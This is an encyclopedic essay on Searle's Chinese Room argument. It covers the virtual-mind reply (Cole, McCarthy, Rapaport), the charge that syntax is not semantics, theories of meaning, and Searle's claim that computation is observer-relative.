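# Virtual minds and the objection that computation is observer-relative

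## The Chinese Room and the virtual-mind reply

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment, published by the American philosopher John Searle in 1980, about whether a computer could understand a language just by running a program. Searle concluded that no program, however well its output imitates a Chinese speaker, is enough by itself to produce an understanding of Chinese. Critics who defend the virtual-mind reply answer that running the program might create a new subject who understands Chinese, distinct from both the person carrying out the instructions and the equipment. The dispute over the reply is about whether such a subject would really exist or whether onlookers would merely attribute one to a mechanism.

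### The room and the memorised program

Searle aimed the thought experiment at what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A human reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, even though the story doesn't include this detail, and Schank's programs could print the same kind of answer. Supporters of strong AI held that the machine had understood the story.

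To test that claim, Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to symbols in another and for handing certain symbols back. He can follow the rules because they identify the symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either.

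The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program that any system could come to understand Chinese by running. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The argument concludes that strong AI is false. It depends heavily on the words "any system" in the first premise, which assume that if anything comes to understand Chinese, it will be the system running the program.

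Searle's critics first responded with what he called the systems reply. They grant that the man understands no Chinese, but say he is only one component, comparable to a computer's central processor. They attribute the understanding to the whole system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. Then, in Searle's words, "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". The man still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system, which is just a part of him, cannot understand it either.

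That last step depends on the principle that if a man does not understand something, no part of him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland attacked a general version of this principle with a story that Damper retells in *The Chinese Room Argument*. Fanatical researchers secretly take over part of a victim's brain and use it to solve tensor equations that the victim himself could not begin to solve. Damper finds the scenario wildly implausible, but that is a weak defence of a principle that is supposed to hold without exception. Still, solving an equation is not the same as understanding one, so Searle could give up the general principle and keep the narrower one about understanding. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block attacked the narrower one. They argued that a man who had memorised the program would not have become the system. He would be more like a case of multiple personality, with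 two persons in one head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese.

### A subject distinct from the operator and the machine

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) had made much the same point in a few lines in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided that he meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's novel the two take turns with one body, whereas in Searle's case Hyde interprets a program that specifies Jekyll. Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, made similar suggestions the same year.

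The virtual-mind reply claims that running a program may create a virtual understander, distinct from both the operator and the whole physical system. Its defenders differ from defenders of the systems reply, who attribute understanding to something already in the room, the man together with his papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what matters for the virtual-mind reply is whether understanding is created, and the operator need not be the one who understands.

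The difference affects how well Searle's memorising answer works. He defeats the systems reply, if he does, by making the man and the system the same thing. But if the understander was never the same thing as the system, the man does not become the understander by memorising the system. John Haugeland objected on these grounds that what the man would notice while consciously carrying out the program is irrelevant, because he only implements the other mind.

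Cole argues that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the one who understands is not Searle, the operator, but a distinct person whose beliefs and desires come from the program and its database. His argument rests on the content of the conversation, which Searle described in little detail. Schank's programs answered questions about third parties in restaurants, but Searle meant his conclusion to cover any program, including one that could hold an unrestricted conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The fluent answers they receive are not Searle's. He did not compose them, they do not report his breakfast, and, apart from his industriousness, his beliefs, memories and personality play no part in producing them.

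### Virtual machines

The word "virtual" comes from computing, where a virtual machine is one specified by software and realised by the activity of an underlying machine. Virtual machines can be layered on one another, as in an ordinary chess program.

The lowest level is a circuit whose parts switch between high and low voltages. Engineers wire it so that certain patterns of voltage make it add two numbers, copy a number, or skip to a different instruction. Those patterns are its machine code, the only instructions the circuit can carry out directly. Few people want to write a chess program in machine code, so someone writes an interpreter, a machine-code program that reads one line of a more convenient language, performs the several machine instructions that have the required effect, and goes on to the next line. While the interpreter runs, a programmer can ignore the circuit and treat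 the computer as one that runs the convenient language directly. That computer, which no engineer has built, is a virtual machine. The chess program, written in the convenient language, adds a further level, with a board, pieces and legal moves.

Descriptions that are true at one level can be false or senseless at another. The chess program may undervalue its bishops while the interpreter and the circuit work perfectly. The bottom level does not have to be electronic. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of plain-language instructions for a person to follow by hand. The person does not need to know how to play or what a move such as "N–QB7" means. Searle's room is a paper machine for conversation. According to the virtual-mind reply, the Chinese speaker is related to Searle roughly as the chess player is related to the person following Turing's instructions.

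The comparison makes the reply understandable but doesn't show that it is true. Hardly anyone doubts that a chess program plays chess in some sense, but the two sides dispute whether a program can supply understanding.

In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, his 1990 comments on Cole, the computer scientist William Rapaport described a stack of software from his own laboratory. His group had a program called CASSIE, meant to model a mind that uses language. It ran in SNePS, a knowledge-representation system the group had written in the programming language Lisp. One version of the Lisp became a program in the language C, which became machine code for a physical computer, an Encore Multimax. Rapaport also corrected Cole on what in such a stack could understand anything. He said that if anything understands Chinese, it is a process, which is a program in execution. A program is a text,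 and a text by itself understands nothing. A process consists of that text plus a changing record of which instruction comes next and what values the variables have.

### Implementing something and being identical with it

Rapaport's other correction concerns an argument of Cole's about what Rapaport calls the "Kornese" room. Suppose that Searle runs one large program that converses in both Chinese and Korean, and that no information passes between its two halves. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions, the Korean answers a quite different set, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Call the apparent Chinese speaker P<sub>c</sub>, the apparent Korean speaker P<sub>k</sub>, and the operator S. Cole reasons as follows:

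1. P<sub>c</sub> and P<sub>k</sub> are different individuals.
2. S is related to both in the same way, so S is identical with both or with neither.
3. If S were identical with both, they would be identical with each other, which contradicts step 1.
4. So S is identical with neither.

Rapaport accepts that the steps follow, but thinks identity is the wrong relation to consider. The operator implements P<sub>c</sub>, which is different from being P<sub>c</sub>. S can implement two distinct things, whereas any two things identical with S would be the same thing. One thing can also have several implementers. Cole had remarked that Searle could lose his job in the room and a replacement could carry on the same conversation.

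So far this helps the virtual-mind reply, which needs the operator and the understander to be distinct. Rapaport, however, held that a machine at the bottom of a stack does whatever the machine at the top does, so Searle in the room does understand Chinese, without knowing it. Cole had tried to avoid this conclusion. In the same way, someone who presses the right keys on a calculator computes a standard deviation, even if they don't know what that is.

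The calculator example works for computing, but it is doubtful that it extends to understanding. A person can compute a standard deviation without knowing what one is, since that only requires reaching the right number by suitable steps. Understanding "hamburger" requires, among other things, knowing what the word means, and the person pressing keys seems to lack that kind of knowledge about standard deviations. Rapaport came close to granting this when he allowed that the operator perhaps does not understand Chinese "except indirectly and ignorantly". Whether or not the example works, his distinction between implementing a Chinese speaker and being one is sound, and anyone who claims that Searle shares the mental states of the speaker he implements needs a further argument.

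### Two strengths of the reply

Cole's conclusion is conditional. As Rapaport noticed, Cole assumes there is understanding in the room and asks whose it is. The weaker, defensive version of the virtual-mind reply is therefore only that the operator's ignorance does not show that nobody understands. A stronger, positive version is that a suitable program would create something that understands.

The defensive claim requires little support. Copeland made a similar point about the room as a whole, and stressed that it concerns only logical validity. He called the operator Clerk and observed that Clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan even though his organisation has plenty. Damper objects that company law creates organisations precisely so that they can own things, and that nothing comparable is true of the room. He is right about the law, and the difference would matter if Copeland were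 arguing that the room does understand. But one counterexample is enough to show that the bare inference from Clerk to the whole is invalid, so Searle needs a further premise about understanding in particular.

Cole's reason and the chess stack do not establish the positive claim. Rapaport thought he could establish it by arguing that the program implements the abstract pattern of a Chinese understander, and that understanding can consist in symbol manipulation alone. Searle rejected the second claim outright.

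All three main objections threaten the positive claim. None refutes the defensive claim, which is about an inference, but they could make it unimportant. If another argument proves that no program creates understanding, it hardly matters that the operator's ignorance doesn't prove it.

The objections use four terms. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them without regard to meaning, and the man in the room has only syntax to work with. Semantics is the meaning or content of symbols or mental states, such as a certain word's referring to hamburgers. Implementation here means the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that it runs. A feature is observer-relative when it holds only because someone treats, uses or interprets a thing in a certain way. For example, a banknote is money only because people accept it as money, whereas its mass would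 stay the same if everyone forgot what money was.

One objection is that a virtual understander would consist only of more symbol manipulation, and syntax alone never yields semantics. Searle had already made this objection in 1980 to the idea of a Chinese "subsystem" inside the man. A second objection is that computation is observer-relative, so a program can run, or bring a subject into being, only relative to someone who already has a mind. A third is that if a system implements a program whenever its successive states can be matched to the program's states, then nearly every object runs nearly every program, and the positive claim would imply that even a wall contains a Chinese speaker.

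## The charge that a virtual mind is only more syntax

Searle's memorising answer concerned one man and what he fails to understand, and a defender of the virtual-mind reply can grant all of it. But Searle also had a more general argument, which doesn't depend on who the understander is supposed to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as he gave it in 1984, with three premises:

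1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.

Searle denied that syntax is constitutive of meaning or sufficient for it, and he concluded that programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them. Syntax would be constitutive of meaning if having a meaning were just a matter of having a certain form and obeying certain rules. It would be sufficient if meaning always came with it, even if the two were distinct.

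The argument also applies to a virtual understander. In the chess example, each higher level was another program, still made up of symbols and rules for manipulating them. If no program is enough for understanding, a program that runs on top of another program isn't enough either, and calling the top layer a person doesn't give its symbols any meaning. On this view, the Chinese speaker Cole described would understand Chinese no more than the man in the room does.

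Searle did not discuss the virtual-mind reply under that name in 1980, and in 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin complained that Searle had still not answered it adequately. The charge is therefore a reconstruction. Searle came closest to making it when he considered a version of the systems reply that divides the man in two.

### The subsystem and the stomach

According to that version, the man who has memorised the program contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and they have little to do with each other. Searle answered that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and what the word "hamburger" stands for, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which meaningless squiggle follows which. He added that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that shuffles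 meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

As far as he could tell, the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands was that the man's answers match a native speaker's and a program connects them with the questions. But he had devised the example to show that a person could have all of that and understand nothing, so he accused his critics of begging the question. He also thought that their reasoning would prove too much. At some level of description his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, yet nobody wants to say that it understands anything. He denied that the Chinese subsystem differs from the stomach by taking in information rather than food, because to the man the Chinese characters are no more informative than food. Only the programmers and the people reading the answers treat the characters as information, and they could treat the contents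 of a stomach the same way.

Defenders of a virtual understander attribute understanding to a particular sort of program, one that could hold an open-ended conversation. The stomach example doesn't refute them, because stomachs don't converse. It is effective against the view that every program with inputs and outputs produces understanding. Still, Searle was right to ask for a principled way to tell systems that have minds from those that don't. Answering like a Chinese speaker is a reason to suspect that a system has a mind, but it doesn't explain what having a mind is.

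His description of the Chinese subsystem is less convincing. He says it knows that one squiggle follows another, but that is what the man knows. The dispute is over whether anything else in the man's head knows more. The computer scientist Michael Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, illustrates the difference with an imaginary program that answers English questions about the programming language Lisp and is itself written in Lisp. Asked "What is CAR?", it replies that CAR is a function that returns the first element in a list. The same question typed directly into the Lisp interpreter produces an error message about an unbound variable. The program has information about CAR that the interpreter running it lacks, even though the interpreter carries out CAR constantly.

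Searle would say that the program's answer means nothing to the program, and the example can't show that he is wrong. It shows only that we can't determine what a higher level lacks by examining a lower one. Dyer makes the same point with a stranger case. Suppose we read in *Science* that a tiny, highly intelligent creature controls all our neurons. It samples the inputs to each neuron, looks up in a big book what the neuron should send out, and says that it has no idea what it is doing. Few of us would conclude that we had never understood English. Searle could reply that a brain with a creature in it is still a brain, with whatever causal powers brains have. That may be so, but his argument would then rest on a theory about brains rather than on the creature's ignorance.

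### Programs on shelves and programs running

The premise that programs are purely formal is true of a program's text, which Rapaport distinguished from the process of running it. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher and persistent critic of Searle, pointed out that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause even a simple addition, let alone a mental state. Nobody had thought it could, so the argument threatens the virtual-mind reply only if it applies to running programs, and a running program is a physical process in which some voltage changes cause others.

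The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The last step is mistaken because it applies what is true of the recipe, a set of marks on paper, to the baking.

Searle had an answer to this in his 1980 article. He allowed that a formal model has one causal power when a machine runs it, the power to produce the next stage of the formalism. Any other causal powers belong to the particular machine and not to the program, he argued, because somebody could always run the same program on a machine that lacked them. He cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown in detail how to build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

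The parody is weak here because a recipe specifies its ingredients, while a program doesn't specify what the machine running it is made of. A cake is crumbly largely because of its flour and fat, and following the same steps with sand would not produce a cake. If understanding also depends on what a thing is made of, as Searle suspected, then running the right program won't guarantee it.

But his answer also weakens his case, because all the machines running a program have more in common than a text. In each machine, one state causes the next, and different inputs would have caused different states. Dennett summed up Searle's view as saying that nobody can give an object a mind by "reorganizing the conditional dependencies of transitions between its states". Dennett believed the opposite, though he thought it unlikely in practice that anything except an organic brain could run the right programs.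 Searle may be right that such a pattern of causes is not enough for a mind, but the slogan that syntax is not semantics doesn't show this, because the pattern is not syntax in the sense that a logician's marks on paper are.

The premise about programs is safe if it means only that describing something as a program mentions nothing but its form. It does not follow that the thing has nothing but form. If a light square counts as 0 and a dark square as 1, a toaster is a device that rewrites 0s as 1s. The toaster also browns bread, which that description leaves out, so there is no philosophical problem about how it gets from syntax to toast. The philosopher Georges Rey argues similarly that engineers pick out a computer's symbols by form alone, but the symbols can have meanings that the engineers' specification omits. Searle later raised a different objection, that even the syntax is not in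 the physics.

Few people in this dispute deny that minds have contents. Searle's example was the belief that it is raining. It is that belief because of what it is about, and people can express it in sentences of many different shapes. Nearly all the disagreement is over whether syntax could ever be enough for contents of this kind.

### Who is begging the question?

Searle supported the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics with the Chinese room, where a man has all the syntax but understands no Chinese. The room supports that general claim only if nothing else in it understands Chinese either. If running the program creates a Chinese speaker distinct from the man, the room is not a counterexample to the view that syntax is sufficient. Searle would therefore have to rule out a virtual understander before using the room to support his premise, and it would be circular to use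 the premise to do so.

The philosopher Tim Crane, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, made a similar charge. Supporters of AI hold that thinking is manipulating formal symbols. Crane thought Searle simply assumed that they were wrong, although Crane agreed with the assumption.

Searle had made the same accusation in the other direction, saying that defenders of the systems reply insist without argument that the system must understand. The accusation is fair against anyone who does insist on this. But the defensive version of the virtual-mind reply only leaves open whether there is understanding, so its defenders don't have to show that there is. The positive version does need an argument, and fluent answers in Chinese are not enough, because the two sides disagree partly about whether such answers indicate understanding.

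According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Shaffer accepted that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but argued that a more modest version succeeds because there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. That possibility would be enough to block Searle's inference, but not to show that a program is sufficient for understanding. A sufficient program would produce understanding in every possible world in which something ran it. And Searle need not grant even the possibility if he can show that the concept of syntax excludes it.

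### Is it true by definition?

By 1989 Searle was arguing this way. He wrote that formal symbols can never be enough for mental contents, because the symbols "by definition, have no meaning" except what someone outside the system gives them. If he was right, the Chinese room only illustrates the premise and isn't needed to support it, so the charge of circularity no longer applies.

He was clearly right about one setting, the artificial languages that logicians build. Logicians list a language's basic symbols and give rules for turning some strings of symbols into others. The rules concern only the symbols' shapes. The logicians assign meanings afterwards, if at all, and they need a separate proof that the rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood. Nobody could work out what the symbols were about from the rules alone.

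Beyond that setting, the definition is not enough for Searle's argument. Treating a symbol as formal means ignoring its meaning, as a typesetter does when picking out metal letters by their shapes. The sentences on the finished page still mean something. By definition, the formal description of a symbol doesn't include a meaning, but whether the symbol has a meaning that the description leaves out is a separate question, as it was with the toaster.

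Two concepts can be distinct and still apply to the same thing. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated this in 1990 with a person who waves a magnet about in a room, produces no visible light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong to say that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The result seems decisive, but the conclusion is false. As the psychologist Steven Pinker explained, the waves are too slow for human eyes to register. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room does not understand Chinese, but they objected to his relying on intuition when we know so little about how meaning works. Searle could answer that a magnet has causal powers, whereas formal symbols have none of their own. That is true of a program's text but doubtful of the process of running it.

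The definition also implies that meaning comes from an outside interpreter. That fits a logician's symbols but not everything that has content. A photograph shows Alan Turing because of how the camera made it. It would still show him if everyone who saw it took him for someone else, so its content does not depend on their opinions. In any case, Searle could not say that all meaning comes from outside interpreters, because he held that the brain's causal powers give human thoughts their content. A defender of the virtual-mind reply then has to say what in a running program could similarly produce content.

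### Meaning from connections among states

Some theorists hold that a system's state gets its meaning from its causal connections with the system's other states. A state might represent kiwis because it connects with states for "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps with stored images of kiwis. "Flightless" might in turn combine a state for "not" with one for "capable of flying under its own power", and so on through a large network that resembles a mental dictionary. Roger Schank's theory was of this type, as is Rapaport's "syntactic semantics". Rapaport holds that understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure, in which words link to concepts that the system also represents syntactically. He therefore rejects Searle's third premise.

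On such a theory, a virtual understander would need a rich enough network. The program's state for the Chinese word for hamburger would have to connect in the right ways with its states for meat, bread, restaurants, burning and paying. A long list of ready-made answers would not be enough. The theory also offers an explanation of why the operator understands no Chinese. His concept of hamburgers has many connections, but none to the Chinese symbols, even after he has memorised the rules. His head would then contain two separate networks, much as Cole supposed that one head could contain two separate persons.

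Dyer imagined one such system, a program called COUNT whose subject is numbers. It would hold a large set of linked schemas, which are structured records of what it has stored about a concept. The schemas would cover numbers, operations such as pairing and comparing, and the difference between a numeral and a quantity. COUNT would also have a memory of particular events, such as the last time it counted to a hundred, and a vocabulary that links English words to the schemas. Asked to multiply 7 by 9, it would retrieve its schemas for multiplication and for the two numbers and use them to recall the answer. It could also say what it thought of the number 63. Dyer said that when one schema refers to another, COUNT will "know about what it knows", and that anyone who thinks knowing requires something extra should say what it is.

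Searle had considered a much simpler version of the example. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" prints "4", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. He said that the symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer, rather than one it lacks information about, and that anyone can add only more symbols. Dennett thought Searle had confused the claim that one cannot derive meaning from syntax with the claim that one cannot derive consciousness of meaning from it. Searle's remark about the computer suggests that he did intend the stronger claim that there is no meaning there to be conscious of.

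A dictionary written entirely in Chinese illustrates his worry. A person who knows no Chinese could follow every cross-reference in it without learning what a single word means. But this example, like the room, is about the reader, and nobody who believes in a virtual understander thinks that the understander is someone reading the program. A better objection is that the connections inside a system may not determine what its states are about. COUNT has an easy subject, because much of what there is to know about 7 is how it relates to other numbers. It is harder to see how internal connections could make a system's states be about hamburgers rather than some other food with the same pattern of connections. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield, who was otherwise willing to let a scientific theory of meaning overrule our intuitions about the room, argued that computational accounts of meaning suffer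 from roughly this indeterminacy.

### Meaning from links to the world

Other theorists explain meaning by a system's causal connections with the outside world. Roughly, on their view, a system has the concept of a kiwi if it uses one of its states to represent the presence of kiwis, and that state has the right causal connection with kiwis. The state could belong to a brain, a computer or a set of water pipes. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan all developed theories of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers combine external connections with internal ones.

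A causal connection alone does not make a state about something, as Searle's example of the stomach shows. The stomach responds to hamburgers far more directly than any conversation program does, but its states are not about hamburgers. This is why the theories concern states that the system uses to represent something. Dretske added that natural selection or learning must have given the state its role. He thought a machine that left the factory complete would have only counterfeit beliefs, though these might be as hard to tell from real ones as good counterfeit money is. A machine that had learned for itself might have real beliefs.

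The Chinese speaker in Searle's original room would probably fail such a test. Its only contact with the world is through slips of paper, and nothing it does depends on whether there is a hamburger nearby. Hilary Putnam argued that a brain kept in a vat all its life, with a computer feeding it an imaginary world, could not use the word "vat" to refer to vats. So defenders who take this approach usually put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs.

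Searle replied that this concedes his main point, because it admits that thinking is not just manipulating symbols. Crane openly accepted the concession. A defender of the virtual-mind reply can accept it too, but would then have to claim only that a suitable program creates something that understands when it runs in a system with the right connections to its surroundings, not that the program is enough by itself. The understander could still be virtual, and distinct from both the operator and the robot.

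Searle also denied that the connections would help. He imagined himself inside the robot, receiving more Chinese symbols. Unknown to him, some come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs. He would be shuffling symbols as before, with no idea that he was seeing or moving anything, and he concluded that the robot has no thoughts about its surroundings. Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a causal link with a little man in the middle is the wrong kind, and had wrongly inferred that no causal link would be right. The virtual-mind reply raises a different objection. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, its answer will depend on what is in front of the camera, perhaps an old friend. If someone telephones Searle inside the robot and asks him the same question in English, he will describe four walls and a stack of instruction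 books. He does not know about the friend, as one would expect if the question in Chinese were put to someone other than him.

On either kind of theory, a state can have content even if the system is not aware that it does. Searle accepted neither kind. In his later work he tied meaning to consciousness, holding that a state has content of its own only if it could become conscious. On that view, neither a network nor a camera could give a virtual understander real contents unless the understander could also be conscious. Searle would then have to show that it could not be, and the room is poor evidence for that because the only consciousness he considers there is the operator's.

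## Searle's argument that computation depends on an observer

When Searle argued that syntax is not enough for semantics, he assumed that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he decided that he had conceded too much. A computer's circuits do switch between voltages, but he now held that the voltages are symbols only because someone treats them as symbols.

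Searle was arguing against the view that the brain is a digital computer, which he called cognitivism. He did not mention virtual minds. He thought the Chinese room argument had already shown that the mind is not a computer program. He also thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain, since computers can simulate the weather and the New York stock market. That left the question in his title, whether the brain is a digital computer. A cognitivist can agree with him that a program is not enough for a mind. Many cognitive scientists believed that the brain contains something like sentences and processes them by their form, and they treated how those sentences get their meanings as a separate problem.

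Even critics of cognitivism treated it as a factual claim that scientists could test, as they had tested whether green leaves carry out photosynthesis. Searle asked what kind of fact about a brain could make it a computer.

### From symbols to observers

Searle's argument begins with Alan Turing's definition of computation. Turing described an abstract machine that works on a tape divided into squares. It can change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and it can shift the tape one square to the left or right. Each instruction in its program gives a condition and an action to carry out when the condition holds. If you open a home computer, you won't find a tape or any 0s and 1s. Searle said that to find out whether an object is a computer, we look for something in it that we could treat as 0s and 1s.

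Almost anything can be used to build a computer. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird mentioned cogs, flowing water and transistors. Ned Block described circuits in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for 0 and 1, and said that an elaborate arrangement of cats, mice and cheese would also work, with a cat pulling open a gate as it strains at its leash. Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a group of trained pigeons.

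Searle next argues that "symbol" does not name a physical kind. Every symbol is a physical thing, such as a voltage or an ink mark, but no physical feature makes it a symbol or makes two things the same symbol. In Searle's view, a 7-volt pulse and a cat pulling at a leash can both be a 1 because somebody counts them both as 1s.

Like computers, carburettors can be made of different materials, but every carburettor has to mix fuel with air, and that physical effect limits what can serve as one. Searle thought that no physical effect defines computers in the same way. In his view, a computer's physics matters only because it has to provide enough distinct states, and changes between them, for someone to label.

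Searle concluded that computational states "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics". He therefore said that the claim that the brain is a computer has no clear sense, not that it is false. He compared asking whether the brain is intrinsically a computer to asking whether it is a book or an abacus.

Searle also argued that, on the textbook definition of computation, everything is a computer and the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. A Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi outline of his argument makes the observer-relativity of syntax depend on that claim, which makes his position seem weaker than it was. He thought that a stricter definition, one that included the causal relations among a program's states, could probably rule out the wall, but that someone would still have to count the states as symbols.

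### Patterns, chairs and hearts

Searle accepted that nature contains patterns that match programs. He said we could no doubt discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of vi, the text editor on his computer. But for those events to function as a computation, an agent would have to give them a computational interpretation. He compared this to explorers finding rocks shaped like chairs. They could sit on the rocks, but the rocks would not have been functioning as chairs until someone used or regarded them that way.

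Searle therefore treated the pattern as intrinsic and the computation as observer-relative. His remarks about hearts make it harder to see why he should divide them this way. In the address he said that hearts intrinsically pump blood, whereas nothing intrinsically computes. But Bolender's *Real Algorithms* quotes two later books in which Searle wrote that even the heart's function is observer-relative. On this view, we say that the heart functions to pump blood because we value survival. If we cared most about glorifying God with thumping noises, we would say that its function was to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

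These statements are consistent if pumping blood differs from having the function of pumping blood, since the heart pumps blood regardless of what anyone values. But the comparison with computing can then be read in two ways. If running vi just means going through a certain pattern of events, it is like pumping, and a circuit could do it with no observer. If it means having the function of computing, it is observer-relative by Searle's standards, but so is everything biologists say about what organs are for.

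Bolender considered whether functions could nevertheless make computation intrinsic. A stone rolling down a mountain behaves in a way that matches some procedure for reaching the bottom, but it isn't following the procedure, because reaching the bottom isn't the function of the rolling. Bolender proposed that the heart does follow a procedure for circulating blood, because circulating blood is its function. This is a sensible way to distinguish the heart from the stone, but it answers Searle only if functions themselves don't depend on observers.

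One suggestion is that a thing's function is the effect that explains, through natural selection, why things of that kind exist. Bolender thought clay crystals were a counterexample. Suppose some crystals have a structure that dams streams into shallow pools. The pools dry out, the wind carries the dust to other streams, and more crystals with that structure grow there. Damming streams explains why the structure spreads, yet it sounds wrong to say that the structure is for damming streams. Bolender concluded that ordinary talk of functions includes a judgement that some effect is good, as Searle had said. A defender of the virtual-mind reply can avoid this dispute by claiming that the understander depends on the pattern of events and not on what the pattern is for.

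### Observer-relative, but neither false nor arbitrary

Searle, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, counted gravity as intrinsic, and five-dollar bills, bathtubs, chairs and nice days for a picnic as observer-relative.

Searle distinguished between whether anyone can check a claim, whatever their point of view, and whether the thing it describes exists independently of anyone's experience. Money depends on people for its existence, but economists can still make checkable claims about it. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars, and a shopkeeper who insists that it is worth fifty is wrong. In the same way, it can be true that an office computer is running a payroll program, even if computation depends on an observer.

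Observer-relative features are not arbitrary. Searle said that some physical systems are much better suited to computational use than others, which is why people build those. He later denied that he had meant "arbitrary", on the grounds that an engineer can't use just any piece of circuitry for a given logical operation.

A feature can depend on a subject without being observer-relative in Searle's sense. A pain exists only while someone feels it, but nobody has to treat it as a pain for it to be one, and other people's opinions can't remove it. Searle thought understanding is like pain in this respect.

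Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, complained that sorting everything into relative and absolute leaves out features that consist in a relation between two things. He gave the example of food in The New York Review of Books, after Searle reviewed one of his books in 2014. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, yet sand is never food. Searle's published answer repeated that all information depends on conscious minds and did not discuss food. Grass nourishes a cow whether or not anyone has an opinion about it, and a state could similarly be a symbol in relation to the rest of a machine without being one in relation to an observer. Searle's best answer is that nourishing a cow is a chemical process, whereas he could find no comparable process that makes something a symbol.

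### The objection to virtual minds

Searle called this "a different argument" from the Chinese room. With the room he had argued that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and now he was arguing that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. It becomes an objection to virtual minds with the help of some further premises:

1. A virtual understander of Chinese exists only if something runs the right program.
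2. Whether something runs a program is observer-relative.
3. Whether something understands Chinese is not observer-relative.
4. So understanding Chinese cannot consist in running a program.

Premise 1 follows from what defenders of the reply mean by a virtual understander. If the conclusion is also true, running the program creates at most something observer-relative, like a five-dollar bill. People might have good reason to talk about a Chinese speaker in the machine, but the speaker would exist only for people who already understood things themselves.

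Searle would support premise 3 by pointing out that a person who understands English does so regardless of what anyone else thinks. Daniel Dennett rejects the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that attributing beliefs to other people, or even to ourselves, is a way of predicting behaviour rather than describing an intrinsic property. A defender who agrees with Dennett avoids the objection but must give up the idea that anyone understands anything in the sense Searle cared about.

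Searle allowed an exception to premise 2. In a 2014 article quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post, he said that when he adds 2 and 2 the computation is intrinsic, because he is consciously adding, whereas a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that people can interpret as addition. But the man in the Chinese room is also consciously following rules, so by Searle's own account the program runs whether or not an onlooker interprets it. The objection therefore does not apply to the Chinese room, the case that started the dispute. Searle could reply that a mind that needs a conscious operator is a poor model for minds in general, since nobody operates ours. That is a fair point against explaining all understanding by programs, but it does not show that the room contains no mind besides the man's.

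Searle also states premise 2 more loosely in the same article, saying that a machine's changes of state are computations only relative to "some actual or possible consciousness" that could interpret them. If a possible interpreter is enough, a machine can compute without an actual one. Similarly, a mountain that nobody ever sees is still visible because of its size and the light falling on it. Searle needs the stronger claim that a machine computes only if somebody has actually used it or regarded it as a computer.

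Searle's conclusion also does not directly contradict the virtual-mind reply, which says that running a program may create an understander. One thing can create another without constituting it. Money exists only by agreement, but a man who loses all his money may go hungry, and his hunger is not observer-relative. Searle could answer that the hunger comes from shopkeepers' attitudes and a lack of food, and that programs, similarly, have no causal powers beyond those of the machines and people involved. But the philosopher Ronald Endicott (1996) pointed out in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* that Searle's reason for denying that symbols have causal powers was that they exist only in the eye of the beholder. So Searle cannot use that denial to support premise 2, and if premise 2 is false, he needs another reason for the denial.

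### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Endicott also complained that Searle used the word "intrinsic" in three ways. Sometimes Searle called a feature intrinsic to physics if the physical facts determine whether a thing has it, and sometimes if the vocabulary of physics can define it. Most often, he meant that the feature is real, as opposed to derived, observer-relative or merely "as if".

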